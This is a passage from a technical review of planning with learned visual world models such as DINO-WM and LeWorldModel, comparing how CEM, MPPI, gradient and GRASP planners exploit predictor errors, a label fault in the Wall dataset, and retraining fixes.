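|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, CEM | 81.6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| DINO-WM, NeverGrad | 54.2 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| DINO-WM, gradient descent | 14.5 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 62.2 | 50.0 |
| JEPA-WM, CEM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 70.2 | 58.2 | 41.6 |
| JEPA-WM, gradient descent | 17.7 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 55.3 | 39.7 |

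With CEM, the new model's clearest gain is on Wall. Its lead on PointMaze is smaller than the variation between training runs and epochs. It also leads on Reach-Wall, but DINO-WM is ahead there when only the final checkpoints are counted, at 31.9% to 29.2%.

DINO-WM's scores here on PointMaze, Wall and PushT are far below the 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90 reported in 2024, mainly because the agent gets only one attempt. It executes a single plan of six blocks, so the fair comparison is with the 2024 open-loop scores of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.86. The PointMaze scores agree, but the score here is 10 points lower on Wall and 20 points lower on PushT. Terver and colleagues planned one block further ahead than the 2024 evaluation, kept ten elites instead of 30, and averaged over the last ten training epochs. They found that success rates were very sensitive to such planner settings, even with the same world model.

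Gradient descent almost never solved Wall, yet it beat CEM on both Metaworld tasks when it used DINO-WM. Terver and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the cost. Moving steadily toward the goal usually works on the Metaworld tasks, but on Wall the agent may first have to move away from the goal to reach the door. In the two typical failures they describe on Wall, the agent either runs into the wall or settles at the edge of the image, where the cost has a local minimum. The second failure can happen even if the model doesn't wrongly predict success.

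Another experiment by Terver and colleagues points more directly to exploitation. They compared attaching the action to every patch with giving it to the predictor as a separate input vector. On Wall, both versions had identical training and validation losses on recorded data, but the version with a separate vector planned significantly worse and occasionally chose extremely large actions. They could not explain the difference and did not check whether the large actions had falsely low predicted costs.

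### Independent tests of DINO-WM

Maes and colleagues ran DINO-WM on their own platform and measured a 92% success rate on PushT, close to the original result. The start and goal in each test came from the same expert trajectory, 25 steps apart. DINO-WM succeeded 86% of the time on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. LeWorldModel scored 94% on PushT and 72% on the cube task.

*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) reports lower success rates for DINO-WM under normal conditions, 78% on PushT and 50% on its cube task. Success rates for nominally the same model and task can evidently differ by tens of percentage points between evaluations.

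When Maes and colleagues took the start and goal states from trajectories of random actions instead of expert ones, and changed nothing else, DINO-WM's success on PushT fell to 20%. LeWorldModel and PLDM, which both learn their own encoders, each reached 50.8%. Changing the size of the pusher as well reduced DINO-WM's success to 4%. DINOv2's broad pretraining did not make the whole system robust, since the predictor had learned only from PushT expert replays. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in a version of PushT with several block shapes. After training on four shapes, DINO-WM solved 34% of problems with two new ones.

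Unfamiliar scenes make the predictor less accurate for every plan, so these drops don't show that the search exploited it more. Prediction error is not a reliable substitute measure either. Maes and colleagues compared the errors on successful and failed PushT episodes for LeWorldModel and PLDM, using 256 trajectories from each source, and found that the two distributions largely overlapped, even far from the training data.

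Terver and colleagues, by contrast, found that success on PushT rose as prediction error fell, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.57 on PointMaze and 0.47 on Metaworld. The two findings are compatible because Terver and colleagues compared stages of training, while Maes and colleagues compared episodes run with one trained model. Training can improve both prediction and planning even if average prediction error doesn't reliably indicate which plan will fail.

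### Evidence from physical robots

None of the success rates above comes from a physical robot. Maes and colleagues note that research on world models relies mostly on simulators because transferring a system to a real environment is expensive, slow and technically demanding.

Terver and colleagues trained a dynamics model on DROID, a large collection of recordings of real Franka robot arms. To evaluate it, they filmed 16 videos of a Franka arm in their own laboratory. The planner received a start image and a goal image from a video and proposed three actions. They compared these actions with the arm's recorded movements but never ran them on the robot.

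They converted the average error $E$ in the planned hand movements into a score of $800(0.1 - E)$, or zero if the error exceeded 0.1. Scores therefore range from 0 to 80 and are not percentages. Their best model, which used a large DINOv3 encoder, scored 48.2, compared with 39.4 for DINO-WM and 42.9 for V-JEPA-2-AC, a world model built on V-JEPA 2.

This test can reveal implausible plans, but it penalizes good plans that take a different route from the recording. A plan can stay close to the recorded movements yet fail to grasp an object. Tests on BridgeData V2, another set of robot recordings, are also offline.

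In preparing the DROID tests, Terver and colleagues found it useful to limit the size of the actions the planner could sample. Actions unlike the training data could harm the plans severely enough to mask improvements in the predictor. This fits the concern that planners exploit errors in the learned model, and it was observed with real camera images rather than simple simulated scenes.

In Robocasa, a kitchen simulator, the best DROID model reached an object in 25.4% of attempts and placed one in 30.7%, without further training. In the reaching episodes, it always predicted the arm's position too far to the left. Because this error affects all candidate plans in much the same way, it can make the arm miss even when the search hasn't picked a plan with an unusually optimistic predicted outcome.

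*World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025) includes sample real-world executions of DexWM, which plans with DINOv2 patch embeddings. These samples show that the approach can run outside a simulator, but not how often its searches return adversarial plans. Measuring that on a robot is laborious because comparing plans from different iterations requires returning every object to its starting position each time.

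### What an episode's score leaves out

An episode with replanning contains several searches but counts as one success or failure. Suppose each search has a 60% chance of returning a plan that fails, independently of the others, and the agent can always try again from where it ends up. The agent then succeeds in 40% of episodes if it is allowed one plan, 64% with two, 92% with five and 99% with ten, although the planner is equally unreliable in each case. A planner can therefore score high with replanning even if many of its plans fail, especially when the protocol doesn't limit the number of plans, as Tian and colleagues report for DINO-WM on Wall.

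Nor does the score record what the model predicted. Terver and colleagues describe three failures on Metaworld that would look the same in a table of results:

- With NeverGrad, the arm got stuck against a wall. The predicted cost stayed higher than with CEM, which suggests that the search had not found a plan the model expected to work.
- Without proprioception, the arm came near its target and then oscillated around it. Terver and colleagues attribute this to the distance measure, since small movements near the goal barely change the image features.
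- On a task that requires moving an object between bins, the decoded prediction showed the arm picking up the object. When they executed half of the plan in the simulator, the arm traveled to the target without it.

Only the third shows the mismatch that defines an adversarial plan, which was recognizable because the predicted pictures could be compared with the simulator's. Without such a comparison, researchers can disagree about why a model did poorly. TD-MPC2, a world model designed to learn from rewards, scored zero in Zhou and colleagues' four success-rate tests and 12% on PushT in Maes and colleagues' evaluation. Zhou and colleagues blame the poor features it learned without a reward signal, while Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose unfamiliar actions whose effects it predicted incorrectly.

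## Executing the plan after every search iteration

An experimenter with a simulator can check whether a search discarded a working plan, which an episode's score doesn't show. After every iteration, CEM has a complete plan, which is the current center of its sampling distribution. Tian and colleagues ran CEM once on each problem with its usual settings and executed this plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state. They did not feed the results back into the search.

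Tian and colleagues' main test used 148 Wall problems for DINO-WM and 200 problems on each of two tasks, Cube and TwoRoom, for LeWorldModel. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube to a target. In TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms through a door, much as on Wall. For each plan, they recorded the predicted cost, the true cost and whether the agent reached the goal. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that Wall's simulator reproduces the recorded trajectories when given the same actions, so chance has little effect on the outcome there.

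### Lower predicted costs, fewer solved problems

| Success rate of CEM's plan | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the best single iteration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| After 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| After 60 iterations | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Solved at any of the first 30 iterations | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 during the search on all three tasks, but success on Wall peaked after 11 iterations. At the released setting of 30 iterations, the planner solved 25 fewer Wall problems than at the peak.

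On Wall, the median true cost also rose after iteration 11, which suggests that the success rate did not fall only because of near misses. The plans ended further from the goal even though the model predicted that they would end closer to it.

The declines on Cube and TwoRoom are much smaller, about nine and seven problems out of 200. Picking the best of 30 success rates after the fact also overstates the peak, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Tian and colleagues therefore chose a stopping iteration on separate problems and applied it to the test problems. This gave success rates of 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube, so those peaks held up. On TwoRoom it gave 0.77, no better than running the full search.

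To find out what the search was selecting for, they executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. In the worked example with 300 candidates, these figures correspond to a rise in the share of optimism from 15% to 56%. If the errors were independent and Gaussian, the spread of true costs would have fallen from 2.4 to 0.9 times the spread of the errors.

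Even at 44%, though, a lower predicted cost goes with a lower true cost on average. If that held on every problem, the elites would still be better than the population they came from, and the plan should keep improving slowly. But the plan got worse. One possible reason is that on some problems the candidates with the lowest predicted cost are actually the worst. Another is that averaging the elites can turn several good plans into a bad one.

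### What the adversarial rate counts

For 122 of the 148 Wall problems, at least one iteration produced a plan that worked. The final plan failed on 64 of those, an adversarial rate of 52%. In the 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the two, the failing plan always had a lower predicted cost than the earlier working plan. The same was true in all 21 cases they could compare on Cube. Predicted cost falls throughout the search, so a later plan will nearly always have the lower value, but the comparison still shows that the model ranked a failing plan above a working one.

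The adversarial rate is higher than the decline in success might suggest. On Wall, the number of solved problems fell from 83 at its peak to 58 at the end of the search, a net loss of 25, but the adversarial rate includes 64 lost problems. The figures differ because many problems were solved for only part of the search, and not all at the same time.

A search can have a high adversarial rate without getting worse. Suppose each of the 30 plans had an independent 10% chance of success. At least one plan would solve 96% of the problems, and the final plan would fail on about 90% of those, even though the success rate stayed at 10% throughout. Real plans change gradually from one iteration to the next, so the effect should be weaker in practice. Still, the adversarial rate is best read together with the success curve, which does decline on Wall.

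Tian and colleagues measured the rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The tasks include Reacher, in which torques move a two-joint arm. For MPPI, they executed the weighted average of the samples.

| World model | Encoder | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Failed by final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | frozen | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
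| DINO-WM | frozen | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | learned | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | frozen | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | learned | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | learned | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | frozen | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | learned | PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | learned | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
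| LeWorldModel | learned | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | frozen | PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | frozen | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | frozen | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

DINO-WM has both the highest and the lowest rates of losing a solution during search. On PushT and PointMaze, the final plan still solved every problem that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration, although with samples this small the true loss rate could be as high as about 6%. A frozen encoder therefore doesn't prevent adversarial plans or make them common.

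LeWorldModel, which uses a learned encoder, also has rates that vary widely, from 7% on TwoRoom to 47% on Reacher. PushT is the only task all three world models share, and their rates on it are all low. On Wall with CEM, the rates are 52% for DINO-WM and 14% for JEPA-WM, a difference the encoder can't explain because both use frozen DINOv2 features.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the seven planners with rates of 14% or more need repair and the other six are sound. They repeated the test on separate problems for ten of the combinations and got the same grouping. The boundary is less sharp than it looks, since JEPA-WM on Wall lost 15 of 104 problems and LeWorldModel on PushT lost 15 of 178.

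A lower prediction loss did not reduce CEM's adversarial rate on TwoRoom. The released LeWorldModel checkpoint contains layers that rescale the network's internal values using stored averages. When Tian and colleagues re-estimated those averages, the validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%, a small increase that may be due to chance.

### A fault in the Wall data

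The high adversarial rate on Wall is surprising because the task is simple and DINO-WM predicts it accurately on recorded data. Tian and colleagues traced the rate to the training labels. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions.

DINO-WM predicts the agent's position along with the image features. It learned both rates of movement with a normal validation loss, and so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes. Suppose the goal is 20 units away in open space. Actions that add up to 10 would get the agent there, but the predicted position would be only halfway. To make the predicted position match the goal, the planner would need actions that add up to 20, which would move the agent 40 units. The adversarial plans on Wall exploit this error with actions that are too large.

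Li and Ning (2026) had separately found the same fault two months earlier in *ViBR-WM*, a study of forecasting from images. They replayed the recorded actions of 16 Wall episodes in the original simulator. The replay reproduced 815 of 816 images exactly, and the remaining one differed imperceptibly. The images and actions therefore agree, and the error lies in the stored positions. These were off by as much as 33.6 units, while the agent's true position had a standard deviation of only about 18 units along each axis.

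If the labels cause the adversarial plans, correcting them should remove most of the problem. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the released model on corrected positions and ran the same CEM search again:

| Wall model | Success of final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.39 | 52% |
| Fine-tuned on positions from the simulator | 0.82 | 5% |
| Fine-tuned on positions read from the images | 0.85 | 3% |

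Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. On 50 problems, fine-tuning on the original labels gave a success rate of 0.42, compared with 0.84 for the corrected labels. The planner, search budget and frozen encoder were the same in both cases, so this comparison isolates the effect of the labels better than any comparison between different world models.

The fault entered through the position data, which the image encoder never processes, so the predictor would learn the wrong rate even with perfect DINOv2 features. *Back to the Features* (2025) describes another DINO-based world model trained on the released Wall trajectories. This model uses only images and actions, so it can't learn the error from the stored positions. Comparing its adversarial rate with DINO-WM's would be informative.

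### Evidence that does not depend on the Wall labels

With corrected labels, DINO-WM's adversarial rates would be 5% on Wall and 0% on PushT and PointMaze, all low enough to place it among the planners that Tian and colleagues consider sound. DINO-WM's most dramatic result is therefore stronger evidence of how search exploits a systematic error in the training data than of how often it finds exploitable errors when the data are correct.

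However, the usual checks can miss faults that a planner can exploit, whether the faults come from bad labels or from a gap in the recordings. The validation loss looked normal, and Zhou and colleagues measured 96% success on Wall with replanning.

Cube shows that adversarial plans also occur without this fault. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) describes LeWorldModel as trained on images and actions, so stored positions could not have caused its errors. Only 3% of the actions CEM chose on Cube were outside the range of the training data, so the adversarial plans mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. In one example, the model predicted success but the arm dropped the cube far from its target. The final plan failed on 16% of the problems that CEM had solved. This effect is much smaller than on Wall, and it comes from a model with a learned encoder.

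For frozen DINO features, the best evidence outside Wall comes from Jia and colleagues, who took 30-step segments from expert recordings and used the end of each segment as a goal. The recorded actions are then a known solution, which can be scored with the planner's own cost. If the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every candidate CEM tried, the search missed a plan that scores better under the model. Otherwise, at least one of CEM's candidates had a predicted cost no higher than that of a plan that works.

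On the robot-arm tasks of Metaworld, CEM with DINO-WM failed on 67 of 112 problems, and in all 67 the model gave at least one of CEM's candidates a cost no higher than the known solution's. Jia and colleagues also found that the candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed on 68 problems. In all 68, its true cost exceeded its predicted cost, by a median factor of 2.3. The known solutions have a true cost of zero, but the model predicted a cost of 0.58 for them, compared with 0.32 for CEM's choices.

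They also compared successful and failed plans for the same problem. The successful plan had the lower true cost in 98% of pairs, but the lower predicted cost in only 25%. Random errors would give about 50%. Predictions were thus more optimistic for the plans that failed, which the simple theory of independent errors rules out. Planners had selected these plans, so the 25% figure doesn't apply to arbitrary actions.

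The results on PushT were very different. On each of 64 problems, Jia and colleagues executed 900 of CEM's candidates, taken from the 1st, 15th and 30th iterations. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost solved 44 problems, and picking a successful candidate whenever one existed would have solved only 47. In 17 of CEM's 20 failures, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates, so the predictor would have ranked it first if the search had found it. This agrees with the 0% adversarial rate that Tian and colleagues measured on the same task with another DINO-WM checkpoint.

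On PushT, Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision and kept the task and planner the same. At full precision, the model ranked a failing candidate above the known solution in 22% of CEM's failures. This share rose to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. For JEPA-WM, such failures became the majority only at 4 bits. Reducing the predictor's accuracy alone can therefore shift the main cause of failure from missed solutions to exploited model errors.

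Jia and colleagues also tested a DINO-WM checkpoint on Wall, where CEM solved 39 of 64 problems. In 19 of the 25 failures, a scripted route through the door had a lower predicted cost than the best candidate in CEM's final population. They classify these 19 as search failures, but a search failure can occur in the same problem as an adversarial plan of the kind Tian and colleagues found. CEM may replace a working plan with a failing one that has a lower predicted cost, while a third plan that it never tried has a lower predicted cost still.

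### Stopping early and searching more

If a long search damages the plan, stopping sooner may help. Stopping at iterations chosen on separate problems helped a lot on Wall, slightly on Cube and not at all on TwoRoom.

Stopping the search at the same iteration for every problem misses some working plans. On Wall, 82% of problems had a working plan at some iteration, but no single iteration solved more than 56%. Some searches find a good plan early and then lose it, while others need more iterations. Choosing the right iteration for each problem would require knowing which plan works, and Tian and colleagues found that they could not reliably determine this using scores computed from the model's predictions.

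A larger search does not solve the problem either. Increasing the candidates per iteration from 300 to 900 did not significantly improve CEM in any of the three environments: success went from 0.39 to 0.45 on Wall, from 0.64 to 0.59 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.76 on TwoRoom. Doubling the number of iterations lowered success on Wall to 0.28.

Whether more search helps depends on why the planner fails. Jia and colleagues quadrupled CEM's population on tasks where they had already diagnosed the failures:

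| World model | PushT, of 96 problems | Metaworld, of 112 problems |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 62 → 70 | 45 → 43 |
| JEPA-WM | 68 → 70 | 27 → 34 |

Before measuring the true costs of the larger search, the researchers predicted that changes in predicted and true cost would be clearly correlated on PushT but not on Metaworld. The rank correlation for DINO-WM was 0.51 on PushT and −0.10 on Metaworld. For JEPA-WM, it was 0.24 and −0.02, a difference that could be due to chance. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 problems, but these reductions had almost no relation to what happened when the plans were executed. JEPA-WM solved seven more problems there with the larger search, a gain that was not statistically significant.

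Chen varied the amount of search at a single decision. The planner was a small network that repeatedly adjusted a plan using the gradient of LeWorldModel's predicted cost. Chen tested it on eight PushT scenes with two versions of the predictor, 16 cases in all. The agent first executed ten actions, then planned with 4, 8 or 12 updates, and used 8 updates for every later plan. It solved 9 cases with 4 updates at that decision, 8 cases with 8 updates, and 7 cases with 12 updates.

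Both losses came from the same scene. With one predictor, going from 4 to 8 updates cut the predicted cost of the selected plan from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. With the other, going from 8 to 12 updates cut it from 21.7 to 7.5, with the same result. The agent planned several more times before each episode ended, so the changed plan may not have caused the failure by itself. One scene in eight is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that the effect is not limited to CEM and MPPI.

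### Conflicting scores on Wall

Published success rates for DINO-WM on Wall without replanning vary widely. Zhou and colleagues reported 0.74. Parthasarathy and colleagues got 0.32 when they tried to reproduce this, but printed the original 0.74 in their results table. Tian and colleagues measured 0.39 after 30 iterations. If the 0.32 comes from 50 problems, its margin of error easily includes 0.39, so the meaningful difference is between these two results and the original 0.74.

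The choice of baseline affects how other results look. Parthasarathy and colleagues retrained the predictor in two ways, and CEM without replanning then solved 54% of Wall problems with one method and 30% with the other. Both methods seem to do harm compared with the 74% baseline, but compared with the 32% baseline, the first is a large improvement and the second makes little difference.

The number of iterations may explain part of the gap. After 10 iterations, where the released Wall protocol stops, CEM's plan solved 54% of Tian and colleagues' problems. Zhou and colleagues report 74% but don't state how many iterations they used. A shorter search would bring the results closer together, but even the best single iteration reached only 56%. A planner with a true success rate of 56% would solve at least 37 of 50 problems (74%) only about 1% of the time.

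The rest could come from stopping each search at the first plan that works in the simulator, as Zhou and colleagues may have done. On Tian and colleagues' problems, scoring searches this way with a limit of 30 iterations would give 0.82. A lower iteration limit could plausibly give 0.74, but nobody has shown that Zhou and colleagues calculated their score this way.

The checkpoint and the choice of problems could matter too. Jia and colleagues succeeded on 39 of 64 problems, a rate of 0.61. This is close to the 0.64 reported by Terver and colleagues, who also planned six blocks ahead with ten elites. Parthasarathy and colleagues chose goals 25 steps from the start, while Jia and colleagues let the environment sample them. To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the search settings, one could run the released checkpoint on one fixed set of problems with 10 and 30 iterations, both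 with and without stopping at the first success.

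## Gradient planning and retraining the predictor

A gradient planner follows the slope of the predicted cost and can arrive at actions unlike any in the recordings. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested whether DINO-WM's predictor becomes less accurate on such actions. They took start and goal states from training trajectories, planned between them with 300 steps of gradient descent, and executed the planned actions in the simulator. The predictor's one-step error was larger on the planned trajectories than on the recorded ones.

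A larger error doesn't by itself make a plan adversarial, because the predictor could also have been too pessimistic. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Parthasarathy and colleagues tracked the gap between model and simulator on PointMaze. The gap grew under gradient planning but was practically absent under CEM. This fits the 0% adversarial rate that Tian and colleagues measured for CEM on PointMaze, but a predictor that is safe with one planner may not be safe with another.

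Decoded images in the first version of the paper (December 2025) show a clear adversarial plan on one Wall problem, where the last predicted frame has the agent at its goal but the simulator places it elsewhere. In two PushT examples, gradient planning reached features that the decoder could not turn into a recognizable scene.

### Online World Modeling

Parthasarathy and colleagues propose two ways to retrain the predictor while the encoder stays frozen. The first, Online World Modeling, collects the outcomes of the planner's own actions:

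1. Take the start and goal of a recorded trajectory.
2. Run the gradient planner between them.
3. Execute the planned actions in the simulator and record the images.
4. Encode these images with the frozen encoder.
5. Train the predictor on the planned actions and the features that really followed them.

If a plan relied on a false prediction, step 5 pairs its actions with their true outcome. The team collected 6,000 such rollouts for PushT, 500 for PointMaze and 1,920 for Wall, and trained for one epoch on each set.

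The method needs a simulator, or a robot that can safely carry out plans that fail. It is also slow. Simulating 25 steps took 0.7 seconds on PointMaze, 1.0 on PushT and 4.5 on Wall, compared with 0.03 seconds for the predictor.

One round of corrections may not be enough, because the planner can exploit new errors in the retrained predictor. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a way to repeat the process when the planner is a trained network. The planner acts in the real environment, its failures are added to the training data, the world model trains on the combined data, and then the planner trains again. The paper's comparisons between planners keep every predictor frozen, so those scores don't measure the benefit of repeating this loop.

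### Adversarial World Modeling

The second method needs no simulator. Adversarial World Modeling makes small changes to recorded transitions, chosen to make the prediction as wrong as possible, and trains the predictor to give the right answer anyway. With $z_t$ for the features of a frame and $a_t$ for the encoded action, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\; \max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty \le \epsilon_z,\; \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \big\| \, p_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\|^2 \right].$$

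The inner maximization searches for the changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ that most increase the predictor's error, with each entry limited to a magnitude of $\epsilon_z$ or $\epsilon_a$, respectively. The outer minimization adjusts the predictor's weights $\theta$ to reduce the error under those changes.

Solving the inner problem accurately for every batch would be expensive. Parthasarathy and colleagues approximate it with one step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way to make adversarial images. They draw each change at random from within its radius, compute the gradient of the error, and update

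$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + 1.25\,\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big).$$

The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every number moves by the same amount. For example, if the radius is 0.1, the random start is 0.04 and the gradient is positive, a step of 0.125 gives 0.165, which is clipped to 0.1. The radii scale with the spread of the features and actions in each batch, and proprioception has its own radius.

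The target $z_{t+1}$ stays the same even though the action has changed, whereas in reality a slightly different push would move the block to a slightly different place. Training on this target therefore makes the predictor a little less sensitive to small changes in its input. This smooths the predicted cost but provides no information about what unfamiliar actions do.

Replacing FGSM with a more thorough attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), did not help. PGD repeats the gradient step two or three times, which raised training time on Wall from 14 minutes per epoch to 20 and 24 minutes, respectively. Using the Adam optimizer without replanning, the planner solved 34% of Wall problems after FGSM training, 8% after two-step PGD and 14% after three-step PGD. With replanning, it solved 94%, 90% and 94%.

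### Success rates after retraining

The revised paper gives these results with replanning, where the agent executes one action block before planning again, up to ten times. The first four rows are success rates in percent. The last two are scores from 0 to 100 for how closely the material matches the target shape.

| Task | Gradient, original predictor | Gradient, online training | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original predictor |
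|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | not tested | 39 | 39 |
| Particles | 74 | not tested | 79 | 80 |

Adversarial training improved gradient planning on all six tasks. Each score covers 50 problems, so the gains are eight problems each on PushT and Wall and 17 on Reacher. The claim that gradient planning with this training beats CEM is weaker, because CEM with replanning had already reached the same scores on Wall and PointMaze in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

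Gradient planning is much faster, though. On PushT, one gradient search took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes on one GPU, while CEM took from a few minutes to more than half an hour.

Success rates with replanning obscure how often single plans still fail. In the first version of the paper, adversarial training raised Adam's open-loop success on PushT from 54% to 82%, well above the 28% that Zhou and colleagues had reported for their gradient planner. On PointMaze, the adversarially trained predictor solved 70% of problems open-loop and 94% with replanning. On Wall, it solved only 34% open-loop but also reached 94% with replanning. The wrong position labels in the Wall data may partly explain the low open-loop rate, because adversarial training reuses them.

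The baseline scores for CEM without replanning on Wall conflict, so whether retraining helped depends on which score one uses. CEM doesn't use gradients, so a clear result could have helped show whether retraining removed false predictions or only made the cost easier to minimize by gradient descent.

Parthasarathy and colleagues favor the second explanation. They plotted the predicted cost on a 50-by-50 grid of action sequences, in the plane through the expert's actions and two gradient plans. Adversarial training removed many of the local minima and narrowed the gap between model and simulator. Online training left the cost surface about as rough as before and did not narrow the gap.

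They infer from this that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that more data and compute alone won't make gradient planning viable. The experiment is too small to support such a strong conclusion. On PointMaze, online training used 500 trajectories and adversarial training used 2,000. On Wall, both used the full set, but adversarial training ran for two epochs instead of one. Online training also raised success on PointMaze by 20 points, which suggests that coverage does matter.

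The first version of the paper was more favorable to online training. It reported that on Wall, the retrained predictor had a lower one-step error on planned trajectories than on recorded ones. But in the revision, the retrained and original predictors have the same success rate on Wall. Lower error on the planner's actions evidently doesn't guarantee better plans, perhaps because the remaining errors still affect which plan the planner chooses.

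It is also unclear how much adversarial training itself contributes on Wall. Parthasarathy and colleagues varied the size of the changes to features and actions, starting from zero. Success showed no consistent trend until the changes to the image features became very large, when it could fall sharply. With both sizes at zero, the method is ordinary further training on the original data. If that works as well as small adversarial changes, much of the gain on Wall comes from the extra training. The flat surface after adversarial training suggests otherwise, but a control with ordinary training on each task would be more convincing.

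The method also works without DINO features. One epoch of adversarial training raised gradient planning with LeWorldModel from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall. DINO-WM gained 16 points on each task.

Parthasarathy and colleagues also tried a much larger action space, using Nymeria, a collection of first-person videos with motion capture. Each action is a change in body pose described by 48 numbers. Over longer horizons, gradient planning ended closer to the recorded final pose with the adversarially trained predictor than with the original. CEM did worse than both over the longest horizon, although it had only 1,280 rollouts to search this space. Nobody executed these plans, and a plan that reaches the same view by a different valid route can still score badly.

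### Retraining for a new simulator

Jia and colleagues retrained DINO-WM's predictor for a different purpose, to adapt it to simulated robot-arm tasks it had not seen. They trained on clips of recorded demonstrations, with the same camera and kind of action blocks that the planner uses. The loss covered three predictions in a row, each starting from the model's own previous output, which trained the predictor for the rollouts that planning requires. They split the tasks into two groups and planned for each group with weights trained on the other.

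During development, CEM solved 23 of 48 tasks with the adapted predictor and 18 with the original. Nine tasks were solved only with the adapted predictor, and four only with the original. In a later evaluation with a protocol fixed in advance, adaptation also gained more tasks than it lost, for both DINO-WM and V-JEPA-2-AC. Retraining on suitable data can therefore help CEM too. But an arm that stood still met the success criterion on 30 of the 48 development tasks, more than CEM did with either predictor. On many of these tasks, the planner still chose movements that led to a worse result than standing still.

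### GRASP and adjustable intermediate states

Another approach keeps the predictor fixed and changes how the planner uses its gradients. In ordinary gradient planning, each prediction step multiplies the derivative by another matrix, so the derivative can grow or shrink enormously over a long rollout.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRASP, a planner that avoids the chain. GRASP treats the intermediate states $s_1, \dots, s_{T-1}$ as variables, which the search can adjust along with the actions. These states start near a straight line in feature space from the current image to the goal. They need not be physically possible, and the path they form may pass through a wall. The search then makes neighboring states consistent with the predictor, and it can do this for all time steps in parallel.

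A planner that adjusts states directly can exploit the predictor in a new way. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal, set the action to zero, and changed the states' features slightly along the gradient. The changed states looked almost the same, but the model now predicted that they would reach the goal in one step. A real agent can't edit the features of its surroundings like this, and an ordinary gradient planner can only change them through its actions.

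GRASP therefore blocks the gradient through the state that goes into each prediction. Its cost is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\| p(\bar s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \big\|^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\| p(\bar s_t, a_t) - z_g \big\|^2 .$$

The bar over $s_t$ means that the planner treats the state as a constant when it computes derivatives. The first term moves each state toward the predictor's output for the previous state. The second term, with weight $\gamma$, pulls every prediction toward the goal. Without it, the states would settle wherever the current actions lead. The planner also adds random noise to the states after each update, which helps it find routes around obstacles.

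During its main search, GRASP blocks the predictor's gradient with respect to the state. Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable objective can ignore this gradient and still have only plans that follow the predictor's dynamics as its minima. After every 100 updates, GRASP therefore refines the plan with 25 steps of ordinary gradient planning through the full rollout. Without these steps, success on PushT fell from 59.0% to 1.6%, so GRASP still depends on the gradients it was designed to avoid, though it uses them only for refinement. Letting the gradient through the states during the main search also reduced success, to 46.6%.

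These tests used world models built like DINO-WM. The table gives open-loop success on PushT in percent, over 500 trials per setting, with the horizon in environment steps:

| Horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 43.4 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

GRASP's advantage appears on longer problems. At 40 steps it was no more successful than CEM, but its median time to a solution was 8.5 seconds, compared with 35.3 for CEM. LatCo, an older planner that adjusts states without blocking their gradients, had a success rate of only 15.0% at 40 steps.

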